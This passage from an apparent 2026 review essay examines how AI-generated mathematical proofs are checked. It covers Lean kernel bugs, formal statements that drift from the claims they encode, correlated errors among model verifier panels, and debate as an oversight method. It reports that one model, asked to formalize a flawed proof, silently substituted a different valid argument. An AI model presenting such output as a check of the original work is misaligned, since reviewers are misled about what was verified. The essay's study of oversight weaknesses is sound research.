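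DeMillo and Lipton object to the fourth condition because a checker is also software, written by fallible people and running on other software that someone has to trust. They say a series of bugs found in Lean in 2026 let its kernel accept invalid AI-generated proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. An independent checker called nanoda also missed the errors because it shared some of Lean's weaknesses. This weakens the Hindustan Times's argument in *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another.

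The Riemann verification partly answers the objection. A formal proof that assumes set theory shows that two of its checkers never accept an invalid argument. The checks also ran on an exported file, so malicious code in the original could not affect them. The proof about the checkers could itself be wrong, but the remaining doubt seems much smaller than with a panel of models such as Naik and colleagues' GPT-OSS-120B panel, which accepted about one flawed proof in seven.

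DeMillo and Lipton's further prediction, that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems, has not held up. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) mentions both the Riemann Hypothesis and a Lean formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Their doubts about understanding are harder to dismiss. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge said he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. If nobody can yet explain the proof, it is incomplete by Tao's rule, even though the evidence that it is correct is about as strong as mathematical evidence gets. Unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reported that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for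 a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

*On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport* (2026), a physics paper, suggests that readers of such proofs could isolate manageable pieces of a long argument and rederive them by familiar methods, perhaps with help from AI.

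### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Lean checks that the formal statement has been proved, but not that it matches the author's claim. This was a small problem for the Riemann Hypothesis, because the vetted statement existed before the proof. A new theorem may need new definitions that nobody has vetted.

In the self-published note *From 67% to 97%*, Rivin (2026) compared how often a formal proof compiles with how often its statement matches the original problem. He gave Aristotle, an automated Lean prover from the company Harmonic, 823 problems from a classic textbook by Pólya and Szegő. Aristotle produced a proof that compiled for 97.6% of them, but only 67.3% of its formal statements matched the problem. At least 31% of the compiled proofs were therefore proofs of a different statement.

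One problem asks for a proof that every whole number of units can be weighed in exactly one way on a balance, using weights of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on that may go on either pan. To weigh an object of 2 units, for example, one puts the 1 beside the object and the 3 on the other pan. Aristotle proved that there is always a way, but not that there is only one. For another problem, about the number of solutions of an equation, it proved several lemmas but never stated the theorem.

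Both errors weaken the result, and a computer check cannot catch this because a weaker statement is only easier to prove. A translation that makes the statement too strong will often be false, so it will have no valid proof. A statement can even be so weak that it applies to nothing. "Every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" is true because there are no such primes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a formalization in kinetic theory, a branch of physics, in which human reviewers caught a statement that held only trivially.

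Definitions can cause the same trouble. DeMillo and Lipton's example is Euler's formula, which says that a solid with flat faces has V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube has 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A cube with a smaller cubical hole inside it has twice as many of each, so the total is 4, and a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0. Euler had no definition that excluded these shapes, and mathematicians took another century to find one. A formal definition that allowed them would make the formula false, so the attempt to prove it would fail. But if the definition allowed only cubes, the formula would be easy to prove, and Lean would accept the proof even though the result was almost worthless.

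### Models as judges of the statement

Someone has to judge whether the formal statement matches the original claim, much as panels of verifiers judge proofs. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) argues that formal checking must end with a person judging, without further formal help, that the formal object means the same thing as the informal one. That judgment matters more as proofs become easier to check.

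Models can still do much of the work. Rivin built a system in which several models reconcile their versions of a statement, and compared it with Aristotle and with single models. The last column of the table is calculated from his percentages.

| System | Statements that match | Wrong statements out of 823 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.8% | 405 |
| Aristotle | 67.3% | 269 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.6% | 217 |
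| GPT-5.4 | 85.2% | 122 |
| Several models reconciled | 97.4% | 21 |

Reconciliation removed more than four fifths of the best single model's errors. That is a much larger gain than panels of different models achieved in judging proofs, perhaps because a missing condition is easy to see once two versions of a short statement disagree.

Rivin's result warrants caution, partly because he was promoting his own system, which is available as an online service. He also doesn't explain in the note who decided whether a statement matched. If models did, they may have made the same errors as the system they were grading. He compares a system that makes many calls with single models, so some of the gain could come from repetition. The system corrects statements as well as judging them, so its score is not the false-acceptance rate of a panel that only votes on finished statements. Textbook problems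 are also short and use standard definitions, which is often untrue of research.

The comparison is at least a smaller job than checking a proof because, as *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* points out, a statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof. An expert can read the definition of the Riemann Hypothesis in Mathlib, even though they could never read 17 million lines of Lean.

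### A true theorem with an unchecked proof

Even when the formal statement is right, Lean may have checked a different argument from the one in the manuscript. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this with a simple example. The theorem is that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. They give a deliberately wrong proof, in which they factor p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claim that both factors are nonnegative. The factorisation fails at x = 0, where p(x) is 1 and the product is −1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1).

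OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was given this proof and asked to write the argument in Lean. The model used the right factorisation and returned a valid proof of the theorem. Anyone who took the Lean file as a check of the written proof would have accepted a wrong argument.

Bastounis and colleagues trace the problem to how models formalize proofs. The model uses the written proof as a guide and keeps revising its Lean version until the kernel accepts it. Nothing in this process tests whether the Lean proof makes the same argument as the written one. If the written proof is wrong, the model can succeed only by finding a different proof.

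They found such differences in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it proves less than the paper claims. For another bound, the Lean code derives a different formula by a different method. They do not claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code proves the main theorem, but they conclude that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other.

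Translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't solve this, because someone has to check the new translation and compare it with the original argument. Bastounis and colleagues also show that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is in general harder than any problem a computer can solve. This rules out a program that always translates correctly, but we can't infer from it how often a good model will mistranslate ordinary papers.

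A formal proof that differs from the paper it formalizes can also be useful, if someone reports the differences. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*, had AI agents formalize a theorem in quantum complexity theory under human supervision. In the process they corrected some side conditions and intermediate error bounds in the published proof, and improved the main result.

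A Lean check therefore establishes that a theorem is true if the formal statement matches it. When the claim under review is a written proof or a manuscript, the check confirms the conclusion but not the argument, so a mathematician who trusted every lemma in the manuscript could still build on a false one.

### Why the critics still need a screen

People who screen with models can accept most of these arguments and reply that there are too few experts and formal proofs to meet the need. Tao himself provides some evidence for this. He writes that a site collecting the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems already has dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has volunteered to check and vouch for. Some of the people who submitted the proofs said they were not qualified to check them.

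The shortage of expert checking is older than AI. *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, in The Indian Express, recalls Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres. After years of work, the referees could not certify the whole proof, so Hales looked for a way to check it by computer. AI has since made new claims much cheaper to produce. Tao notes that an attempt at a research problem in the second First Proof batch cost tens to hundreds of dollars in computing.

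Formalization is becoming faster, but it still takes far more work than a model vote. Lu and colleagues needed 63 days and 126,367 lines of Lean for one core theorem, or about 2,000 lines a day. They say earlier landmark projects took specialist teams years. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Axiom used AI agents to turn the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages, into some 16 million lines of Lean, or roughly 2,100 lines per page. The figures come from the company, and the article doesn't give the cost.

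These projects all succeeded, so they don't show how often such attempts fail. OpenAI's release gives a rough idea of how much new research gets a formal proof. DeMillo and Lipton report that Lean had checked 162 of the 722 manuscripts, or 22%. It's unclear how many of the other 560 OpenAI tried to formalize. At the pace of Lu and colleagues' project, formalizing one theorem from each of those 560 would take about two months with a separate team on each manuscript.

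A screen could determine which manuscripts to formalize first and which to send to an expert. A failed formalization would be a poor reason to discard a manuscript, because the failure may have nothing to do with the proof. According to an Axiom researcher, Lean's libraries had a huge gap in algebraic geometry until recently. A valid proof in that field could have failed because the libraries lacked the definitions it needed.

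If formalization became easier and most manuscripts arrived with a Lean proof, panels of models could focus less on finding false steps and more on comparing the statements, definitions and written arguments with the code. Experts would still have to decide which results are new, properly credited and worth reading, because Lean doesn't check any of these.

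## Whether verifiers make the same mistakes

The arithmetic for voting was based on the assumption that verifiers err independently: if one verifier accepts a flawed proof, the next is no more likely to accept that proof than any other flawed one. Twelve verifiers may be little better than one if they all accept the same flawed proofs, so the value of a vote depends on how much their errors overlap.

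### The effective number of votes

Two verifiers have correlated errors if they are wrong about the same claims more often than their separate error rates would produce by chance. Suppose each accepts 20% of invalid proofs. If they err independently, both accept 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If both in fact accept 10.4%, the correlation between their errors is

r = (0.104 − 0.04) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4.

The denominator is the variance of one verifier's error. A correlation of 0 means that the verifiers' errors overlap no more than expected by chance. When the verifiers have equal error rates, a correlation of 1 means that they always err on the same proofs.

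For a panel, consider the share of its n members that are wrong about a proof. If each error has variance s² and every pair has correlation r, this share has variance s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For m independent verifiers, it would be s²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent votes:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With 12 votes and r = 0.4, m is 12/5.4, or about 2.2. Adding more verifiers would barely help, because m cannot exceed 1/r, which is 2.5 here.

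The formula gives only the variance of the vote share, not the chance that every verifier is wrong. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) warn in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that it doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote either. Two hypothetical panels show why. In both, each of the twelve verifiers accepts 20% of invalid proofs, and every pair has a correlation of 0.4.

- In the copying panel, all twelve give the same verdict on 40% of the invalid proofs, and that verdict is wrong a fifth of the time. They judge the other proofs independently.
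- In the hard-proofs panel, nobody errs on 62% of the invalid proofs. On the remaining 38%, each verifier independently has a 52% chance of accepting.

| Panel of twelve | Invalid proofs that all 12 accept | Invalid proofs that at least 7 accept |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | under 0.000001% | 0.4% |
| Copying panel | 8% | 8% |
| Hard-proofs panel | 0.015% | 17% |

Both correlated panels have 2.2 effective votes. A veto vote stops almost every invalid proof in the hard-proofs panel but does no better than a majority vote in the copying panel, so a designer who knows only r cannot tell which rule to use.

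The effective number can rise while a panel gets worse. Hossain and colleagues had ten judges choose the better of two responses, then reversed some of the reference labels to imitate a group of judges failing together. As they raised the share of reversed labels to 20%, the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though the majority's choices became less reliable.

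### Random variation and shared blind spots

Adding votes from repeated runs of one model averages out random variation between the runs. Blind spots, which are errors the model overlooks in nearly every run, need a different remedy because the added votes only repeat the mistake.

Sampling a model many times estimates how often it rejects a particular proof. With 16 runs, the standard error is at most 12.5 percentage points, and with 64 runs it is at most 6.25. But even an exact rejection rate may not separate valid proofs from invalid ones. If the model rejects a valid proof 90% of the time and an invalid one 60% of the time, no threshold on the rejection rate can reject the invalid proof and keep the valid one.

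Nie and colleagues tested how far repetition helps by increasing the number of judgments per solution from 1 to 64, using GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5-mini on Putnam100 and FirstProof-Eval. They again used the best threshold under each ceiling on false rejection. Most of the curves flattened within the first few dozen judgments. With GPT-OSS-120B and a 5% ceiling, the share of invalid solutions rejected on Putnam100 fell from 41.4% with 16 judgments to 39.7% with 64, a difference of one solution out of 58. On FirstProof-Eval, the share stayed at 35.6%, so most invalid solutions still passed on both benchmarks.

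Both kinds of mistake cause this limit. GPT-OSS-120B accepts some invalid solutions in most of its judgments, and it rejects some valid ones so often that the threshold for rejection has to be high to protect them. A rule that rejected a solution only if all 16 judgments were rejections caught 19.7% of the invalid solutions on Putnam100 and 29.8% on FirstProof-Eval.

Checking verifiers one at a time doesn't reveal whether they share a blind spot. The forum note *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* makes this point about prover-estimator debate, whose guarantee relies on a majority vote over independent pieces of evidence. Suppose a hidden flaw makes every piece fail together 10% of the time and nothing else goes wrong. Auditing a single piece shows a 10% error rate, just as it would if the pieces were independent. A majority vote over 25 independent pieces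 would almost never fail, but with the shared flaw it fails 10% of the time, however many pieces there are. According to the note, nobody who works on debate has checked it, though the calculation above needs only a line of algebra. Finding such a flaw requires running several verifiers on the same labelled claims and counting how often they are wrong together.

### When one model writes the answer and the check

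A model that checks a solution can also make the same errors as the model that wrote it. This overlap is probably greatest when one model does both. *Cross-Family Symbolic Verification for Contamination-Robust Selective Prediction on LLM Math Reasoning* (Alwani and Wang, ICML 2026) measured this on MATH-500, a set of competition problems graded by difficulty. The solver, Alibaba's small mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, wrote both a solution and the tests that its answer had to pass.

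An invented example shows how such a test can fail. A solver has to count the two-digit numbers whose digits add up to 9. It forgets that the last digit can be 0, so it misses 90 and answers 8 instead of 9. It then writes a program that tries every pair of digits from 1 to 9. The program also finds 8, so the wrong answer passes.

Alwani and Wang report a false-acceptance rate of 13.8% for this kind of self-checking. The rate rose from 1.4% at the easiest of five difficulty levels to 30.8% at the hardest, so the check was weakest on the problems where it was most needed. Their abstract doesn't define the rate. If it is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, rather than the share of wrong answers that are accepted, part of the rise comes from the solver getting more of the hard problems wrong.

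Their remedy keeps the solution away from whoever writes the check:

1. A large model from a different family reads only the problem statement and writes a program that takes an answer and tests it. The program uses SymPy, a Python library for algebra.
2. A filter that needs no reference answers screens out unreliable programs.
3. The program runs in an isolated environment, and the system accepts an answer only if programs written by different models agree.

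In the example, a model that had never seen the solution would probably loop over the numbers from 10 to 99, count nine of them and reject the answer 8.

On 498 MATH-500 problems, the strict version accepted 171 answers (34.3%), and all 171 were right. The true error rate among accepted answers could still be as high as 2.1%. The strictness reduced coverage, because the system also left out any right answers it could not confirm. A version with program writers from Meta, DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba accepted 69 of 175 answers, again without an error.

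MATH-500 is an unusually favourable test, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B can reproduce 54.6% of it word for word. On competitions held after the model's training data ended, coverage fell to between 3% and 12%. The accepted answers were still right, but one of these sets had only 15 accepted answers for 125 problems, and 15 right out of 15 is compatible with a true error rate of about 20%. The checking model was also larger, came from another family, never saw the solution and wrote code instead of giving an opinion, and the published figures don't show how much each of these changes contributed.

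For proofs, the method could test examples but not the argument, so it would have missed the reversed step in the earlier proof of a true inequality. A verifier of proofs has to read the argument and may be swayed by it. A screen could still use a separate model to list, from the problem statement alone, the cases and conditions any proof must cover, and then compare the proof with that list. None of the studies discussed here tests this.

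### How often different model families err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of whether models make the same mistakes. It uses the published answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and of 349 models to about 12,000 others. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time in the 71-model set, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In the 349-model set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

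In the 71-model set, models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers about 2 points more often, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with an increase of more than 5 points. Some of this agreement must come from the questions themselves, because a well-designed wrong option attracts people and models alike. Random choice is therefore too low a baseline, and the true excess agreement is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

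Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that corrects for accuracy. It subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, then divides by the most that agreement could exceed that level:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two verifiers that are each right 80% of the time would agree by chance on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of yes-or-no verdicts. If they agree on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option. By this measure, too, more capable models made more similar mistakes.

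Nine judge models then marked written answers from 39 models without seeing the right answers, which is close to what a screen does. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after a correction for those models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as right and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the smaller Qwen 41%. A screen should therefore use verifiers that differ from the model that wrote the claim as well as from one another.

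Three studies from 2026 directly measured how strongly judges' errors correlate. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and scored their answers against the majority view of 100 people. Hossain and colleagues used pairs of responses with a known preference, and *SynthAVE* (2026) had models check labels for products in online shops.

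| Study | Judges | Average correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and instruction | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 open-weight models, two instructions each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The nine judges in Kohli's study agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. Independent judges with the same error rates would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02%. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge. But many of the sentences are ambiguous, and by the same formula ten human annotators were equivalent to only four to six independent votes. Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most of the 100 people did not choose.

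The three frontier models that Hossain and colleagues tested were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Frontier models' errors were almost uncorrelated with those of open-weight models (0.07). Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three strongest models alone still did better, at 93.3%, because the weaker judges made more errors.

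The studies differ on how much it helps to mix models from different developers. In Kohli's panel, models from different families were nearly as correlated (0.39) as models from the same one (0.44), and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *SynthAVE* found a larger gap, 0.34 across families and 0.53 within them. Its panel included some models more than once, with different instructions, which probably explains much of the difference.

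Rewording the instruction made almost no difference in Kohli's study, and telling the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Naik and colleagues did obtain gains by varying the instructions to one model, but they told the model to look for different faults, whereas Kohli's versions all asked the same question in different words. Varying the task therefore seems to help a panel more than varying the wording.

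### From multiple choice to proofs

Two verifiers that are both wrong about a proof must have given the same verdict, because they can only judge it correct or incorrect. The agreement rates on multiple-choice questions, where two models can pick different wrong options, therefore have no counterpart for proofs. The useful measure is how often both verifiers are wrong about the same proof.

The link between accuracy and overlap seems more likely to carry over. Strong verifiers all catch the obvious errors, so the ones they miss are likely to be subtle and hard for other strong verifiers too. The verifiers in *AdvancedMathBench* struggled with flaws that show only when one considers the whole argument, so this may be a weakness that verifiers share.

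No 2026 study appears to have measured error correlation between model families on proofs. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) comes close by reporting how many of 53 faulty proofs each model passed. DeepSeek-Reasoner passed 28 and o4-mini about 21. If their errors were independent, about 11 proofs would have passed both models, but the actual overlap could be anywhere from 0 to about 21. Gemini 3.1 passed none of the 53, so no faulty proof in the set got past every model.

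Grayzel's results on 1,000 competition proofs allow a rough estimate of how correlated the errors of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma-4-31B are. Individually, the three judges accepted 10%, 18% and 28% of the invalid proofs, respectively. If their errors were independent, all three would have accepted the same invalid proof about 0.5% of the time. They did so 7% of the time, so both other judges accepted about seven in ten of the invalid proofs that DeepSeek accepted.

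At least two judges accepted 16% of the invalid proofs and all three accepted 7%, so exactly two accepted 9%. A proof accepted by exactly two judges is a shared error for one pair of judges, and a proof accepted by all three is a shared error for three pairs. On average, a pair therefore erred together on (9 + 3 × 7)/3, or 10%, of the invalid proofs, compared with about 3% if their errors were independent. This gives a correlation of about 0.5, and the same calculation for wrongly rejected valid proofs also gives about 0.5. At that correlation, three judges from three developers were worth about one and a half independent votes.

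This estimate starts from rounded figures, and mistakes in the human grades could inflate it. If a grader wrongly failed a valid proof and all three judges passed it, the calculation counts three correct verdicts as a shared error. The judges also had a reference solution, which would not be available when screening new mathematics. Still, the estimate is within the range of the 2026 studies on other tasks, and it gives no reason to think proofs are an exception.

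### Whether consensus escapes the trade-off

A single verifier that becomes stricter accepts fewer invalid claims but rejects more valid ones. *MAVERICK* (Dong, Yao and Dong, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, claims that consensus can avoid this trade-off. Its system has three agents with different sources of evidence, thresholds and criteria. It releases an output automatically only if all three agree, and sends ambiguous cases to a person. If each agent independently passes an invalid output with probability p, all k agents do so with probability pᵏ.

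The proof assumes conditional independence, meaning that among invalid claims, one verifier's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. This assumption fails when some errors in the proofs being checked are subtler than others, because a subtle error makes every verifier more likely to accept.

Dong and colleagues tested the system on references generated by language models, and it accepted none of the 1,280 that were fabricated. They call this consistent with a predicted failure rate of at most 2.4 in 100,000, but it is also consistent with a rate about a hundred times higher, so the test provides little evidence about whether the errors were independent. Independence is also more plausible for references, where agents can consult different sources, than for proofs, where every verifier reads the same text. The system avoided some errors by declining to decide, since 6.6% of the verdicts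 were ambiguous.

When Grayzel's panel judged proofs, the majority vote lowered both error rates by only about two points compared with GPT-OSS-120B alone, to 16% false acceptance and 9% false rejection. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have lowered them to about 9% and 3%.

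## When moving from a vote to a debate helps

A debate can correct some errors that a vote can't, but it can also overturn correct verdicts. Debate improves screening only if the corrections outnumber the new mistakes.

### Why exchanging answers is not enough

Choi and colleagues proved that debate does not raise agents' expected accuracy if they only combine one another's answers. In their model, each agent gives every possible answer a weight and chooses an answer with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for each agent that gave that answer, without checking whether the answer is right.

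Suppose five agents each start with a total weight of 10, with 6 of it on the right answer, so each is right with probability 0.6. On average, three of their five first answers are right. After an agent adds all five answers to its weights, its average chance of being right is (6 + 3)/(10 + 5), which is still 0.6. In a single debate, the chance rises to 11/15 (73%) if all five first answers are right and falls to 7/15 (47%) if only one is. Over many debates these changes average out to zero, so the chance of being right is what mathematicians call a martingale.

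Voting helps these agents. A majority vote on their five initial answers is right 68.3% of the time. If they exchange answers once before voting, this falls to 67.5%, because they have all read the same answers and tend to be wrong on the same problems.

Choi and colleagues also followed a panel of Qwen2.5-7B agents through five rounds on seven benchmarks. The agents' average accuracy rose by about one point on one benchmark and changed by less than a point on three others. It fell from 54.0% to 49.4% in arithmetic, from 77.4% to 72.9% on school-level word problems, and from 49.4% to 40.5% in formal logic. On these three tasks the agents did worse than the theory predicts for neutral mixing.

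The theorem does not apply if agents have a signal that favours the truth, such as the ability to tell a sound argument from an unsound one. *When Debate Helps* (October 2026) tested for such a signal in two small models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B. The researchers kept the question and the candidate answers fixed and changed only what the model read from its peers. Some messages contained correct or incorrect reasoning with every mention of the final answer removed. The odds a model assigned to the right answer were typically at least seven times higher after correct reasoning than after incorrect reasoning of the same length, so the content of the argument mattered.

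The models also followed their peers' conclusions. Three short messages supporting the right answer raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, but messages that withheld the answer left it at about 32%. The published results for this test include no messages supporting a wrong answer, so some of the gain may be conformity, which would help a wrong majority just as much.

### Headroom, recovery and damage

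Recoverable headroom is the share of cases in which the vote is wrong but at least one panel member has the right answer. *When Debate Helps* uses it to divide the gain from a debate into three parts:

gain = H × R + U × N − V × D.

- H is the recoverable headroom, and R is the share of those cases that the debate corrects.
- U is the share of cases in which the vote is wrong and no member has the right answer, and N is the share of those that the debate nevertheless gets right.
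- V is the share of cases that the vote has right, and D is the share of those that the debate spoils.

The formula only counts outcomes, so it holds for any procedure that follows a vote. The next table gives the counts for four panels on 300 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, a test of academic subjects. Each panel consisted of four copies of one model with small random changes to its weights. The researchers chose copies that could solve different practice questions from one another, which they judged either from the known answers or only from how often the copies agreed.

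| Panel | Vote wrong, a member right | Corrected | Newly right | Spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, chosen by agreement | 35 | 16 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Qwen3-4B, chosen by known answers | 25 | 12 | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| OLMo-3-7B, chosen by agreement | 44 | 16 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| OLMo-3-7B, chosen by known answers | 46 | 12 | 1 | 6 | 7 |

When the first vote was wrong but a member had the right answer, the debates corrected the result in a quarter to a half of cases. They also changed enough right answers to wrong ones to cancel at least a third of those corrections. Across five benchmarks, three of them in mathematics, the Qwen3-4B panels had 7 to 8 points of headroom and ended 1.6 to 2.5 points more accurate than their first vote.

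That comparison favours debate because the first vote used only four answers. With a similar number of calls, a vote over 20 separate answers from Qwen3-4B averaged 71.6%, compared with 74.8% for an ordinary debate. For OLMo-3-7B, the averages were 58.2% and 60.1%. But about three quarters of debate's lead with Qwen came from 60 questions on morality, where debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. On the two mathematics benchmarks, MATH500 and AMC12 (an American school competition), the vote did better in three of the four pairings of model and benchmark.

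Headroom alone doesn't guarantee that debate will improve accuracy. On MATH500, all four OLMo-3-7B panels had 3.3 to 6.3 points of headroom, and some member had often found the right answer, but each panel was slightly less accurate after the debate than in its first vote.

All these tasks have short answers, such as a letter or a number. If verifiers of a proof can only accept or reject it, anyone who dissents from a wrong verdict must be right, so every wrong verdict is either recoverable or unanimous. With short answers, U also includes questions on which the members gave several different wrong answers, and their disagreement could still alert them to a mistake. Qwen3-4B's debates reached the right answer in 7% to 10% of the cases in U. The rate would probably be lower for unanimous errors on proofs, where no verifier starts with an objection.

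### An example with 1,000 claims

Suppose a panel votes on 1,000 claims and gets 100 wrong. At least one member has the right verdict on 60 of these, and the panel is unanimously wrong on the other 40. Debate corrects 30 of the 60. If every claim is debated and debate also turns 27 of the 900 correct verdicts (3%) into wrong ones, the net gain is only three correct verdicts.

Suppose that 15 of those 27 spoiled verdicts came from split votes and 12 from unanimous ones. Debating only the split votes still gets all 30 corrections but spoils 15 verdicts instead of 27, for a net gain of 15. If the panel was also split on 200 of the 900 claims it judged correctly, this takes 260 debates instead of 1,000.

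| Claims debated | Debates | Corrected | Spoiled | Net gain | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| All | 1,000 | 30 | 27 | 3 | 97 |
| Split votes only | 260 | 30 | 15 | 15 | 85 |

The example assumes that no debate corrects a unanimous error. If debates corrected 7% to 10% of the 40 unanimous errors, as they did for Qwen3-4B's short answers, debating everything would gain six or seven verdicts, still fewer than 15.

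Debating only split votes cannot correct unanimous errors, so even a perfect debate would leave all 40 in place. For Grayzel's panel of three judges, a perfect debate on every split vote would lower false acceptance from 16% to 7%, the share of invalid proofs that all three accepted. By the same rounded figures, false rejection would fall from 9% to about 4%, and about a quarter of the proofs would need a debate.

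Real debates make mistakes, so even split votes aren't always worth debating. If w is the share of split votes that are wrong, debating them improves accuracy only if wR is greater than (1 − w)D. In the example, R is 50% and D is 15/200, or 7.5%, so debate helps only if more than 13% of the split votes are wrong. Of the 260 split votes, 60 are wrong, or 23%.

### Judges who change their minds

Recovery and damage rates depend on who judges the debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) measured how often human and model judges change their answers. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. For each pair, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement in three short turns. The judge chose a statement before reading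 the debate and again afterwards.

The researchers balanced their human judges so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. Among 92 judges, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen changed from the wrong statement to the right one, and four did the opposite. A control group instead questioned a single adviser, who argued for one of the statements whether or not it was true. Accuracy in that group went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although the judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

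After reading the debates, 19 of the 54 judges who began with the wrong answer (35%) switched to the right one, and 4 of the 38 who began with the right answer (11%) switched to the wrong one. By the formula, at those rates, a group that began above about 77% accuracy would become less accurate after reading the debates. Better-informed judges might have different rates, but they have less to gain.

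Most of the AI judges began above that level. Without any planted belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and the three other commercial models moved by about three points or less. The small open-weight models all did worse after the debate. Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, mostly because it favoured whichever argument came first. It was right 67.7% of the time when the true statement's defender went first and 27.3% when that defender went second. A screen that uses a small model as judge should therefore present each debate in both orders.

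To get AI judges that started out wrong, the researchers wrote a true or false belief about the topic into each judge's instructions. They tested seven panel set-ups, five of which used only copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The debate mostly strengthened whatever belief a judge started with. After reading it, judges with a true belief gained 4.0 to 7.9 points, and judges with a false one lost 1.7 to 12.6.

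This pattern is tentative because only 4 of the 14 changes remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. Judges also had instructions to answer from the assigned perspective but revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, so a judge that kept its false belief may have just been following instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception. When it judged alone with a false belief, its accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

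Some panels then discussed the debate among themselves. In panels of three Sonnet copies, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, and judges in the majority 8%. When the panel had to reach a consensus, minority judges changed their answer 54% of the time and majority judges 5%, and the panel's accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Minority judges with a true belief gave up the right answer more often (25.8%) than misled ones adopted it (17.7%), although the judges with a true belief were more confident. That difference could also be due to chance.

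Panels that mixed models did better. In panels of seven judges drawn from five models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Minority judges who were wrong switched to the right answer 27.8% of the time, while those who were right abandoned it only 11.1% of the time. The judges also had different personas, so mixing models may not fully explain the improvement. Still, a debate over a split vote depends on a correct dissenter holding out, and copies of one model seem poorly suited to that.

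Further discussion did not help people either. Among human judges in discussion groups, 63.0% had the right answer after the debate and 62.2% had it after talking to one another. A confidence-weighted vote among three people who had read the debates separately did better, at 65.3%.

### Objections that the judge can check

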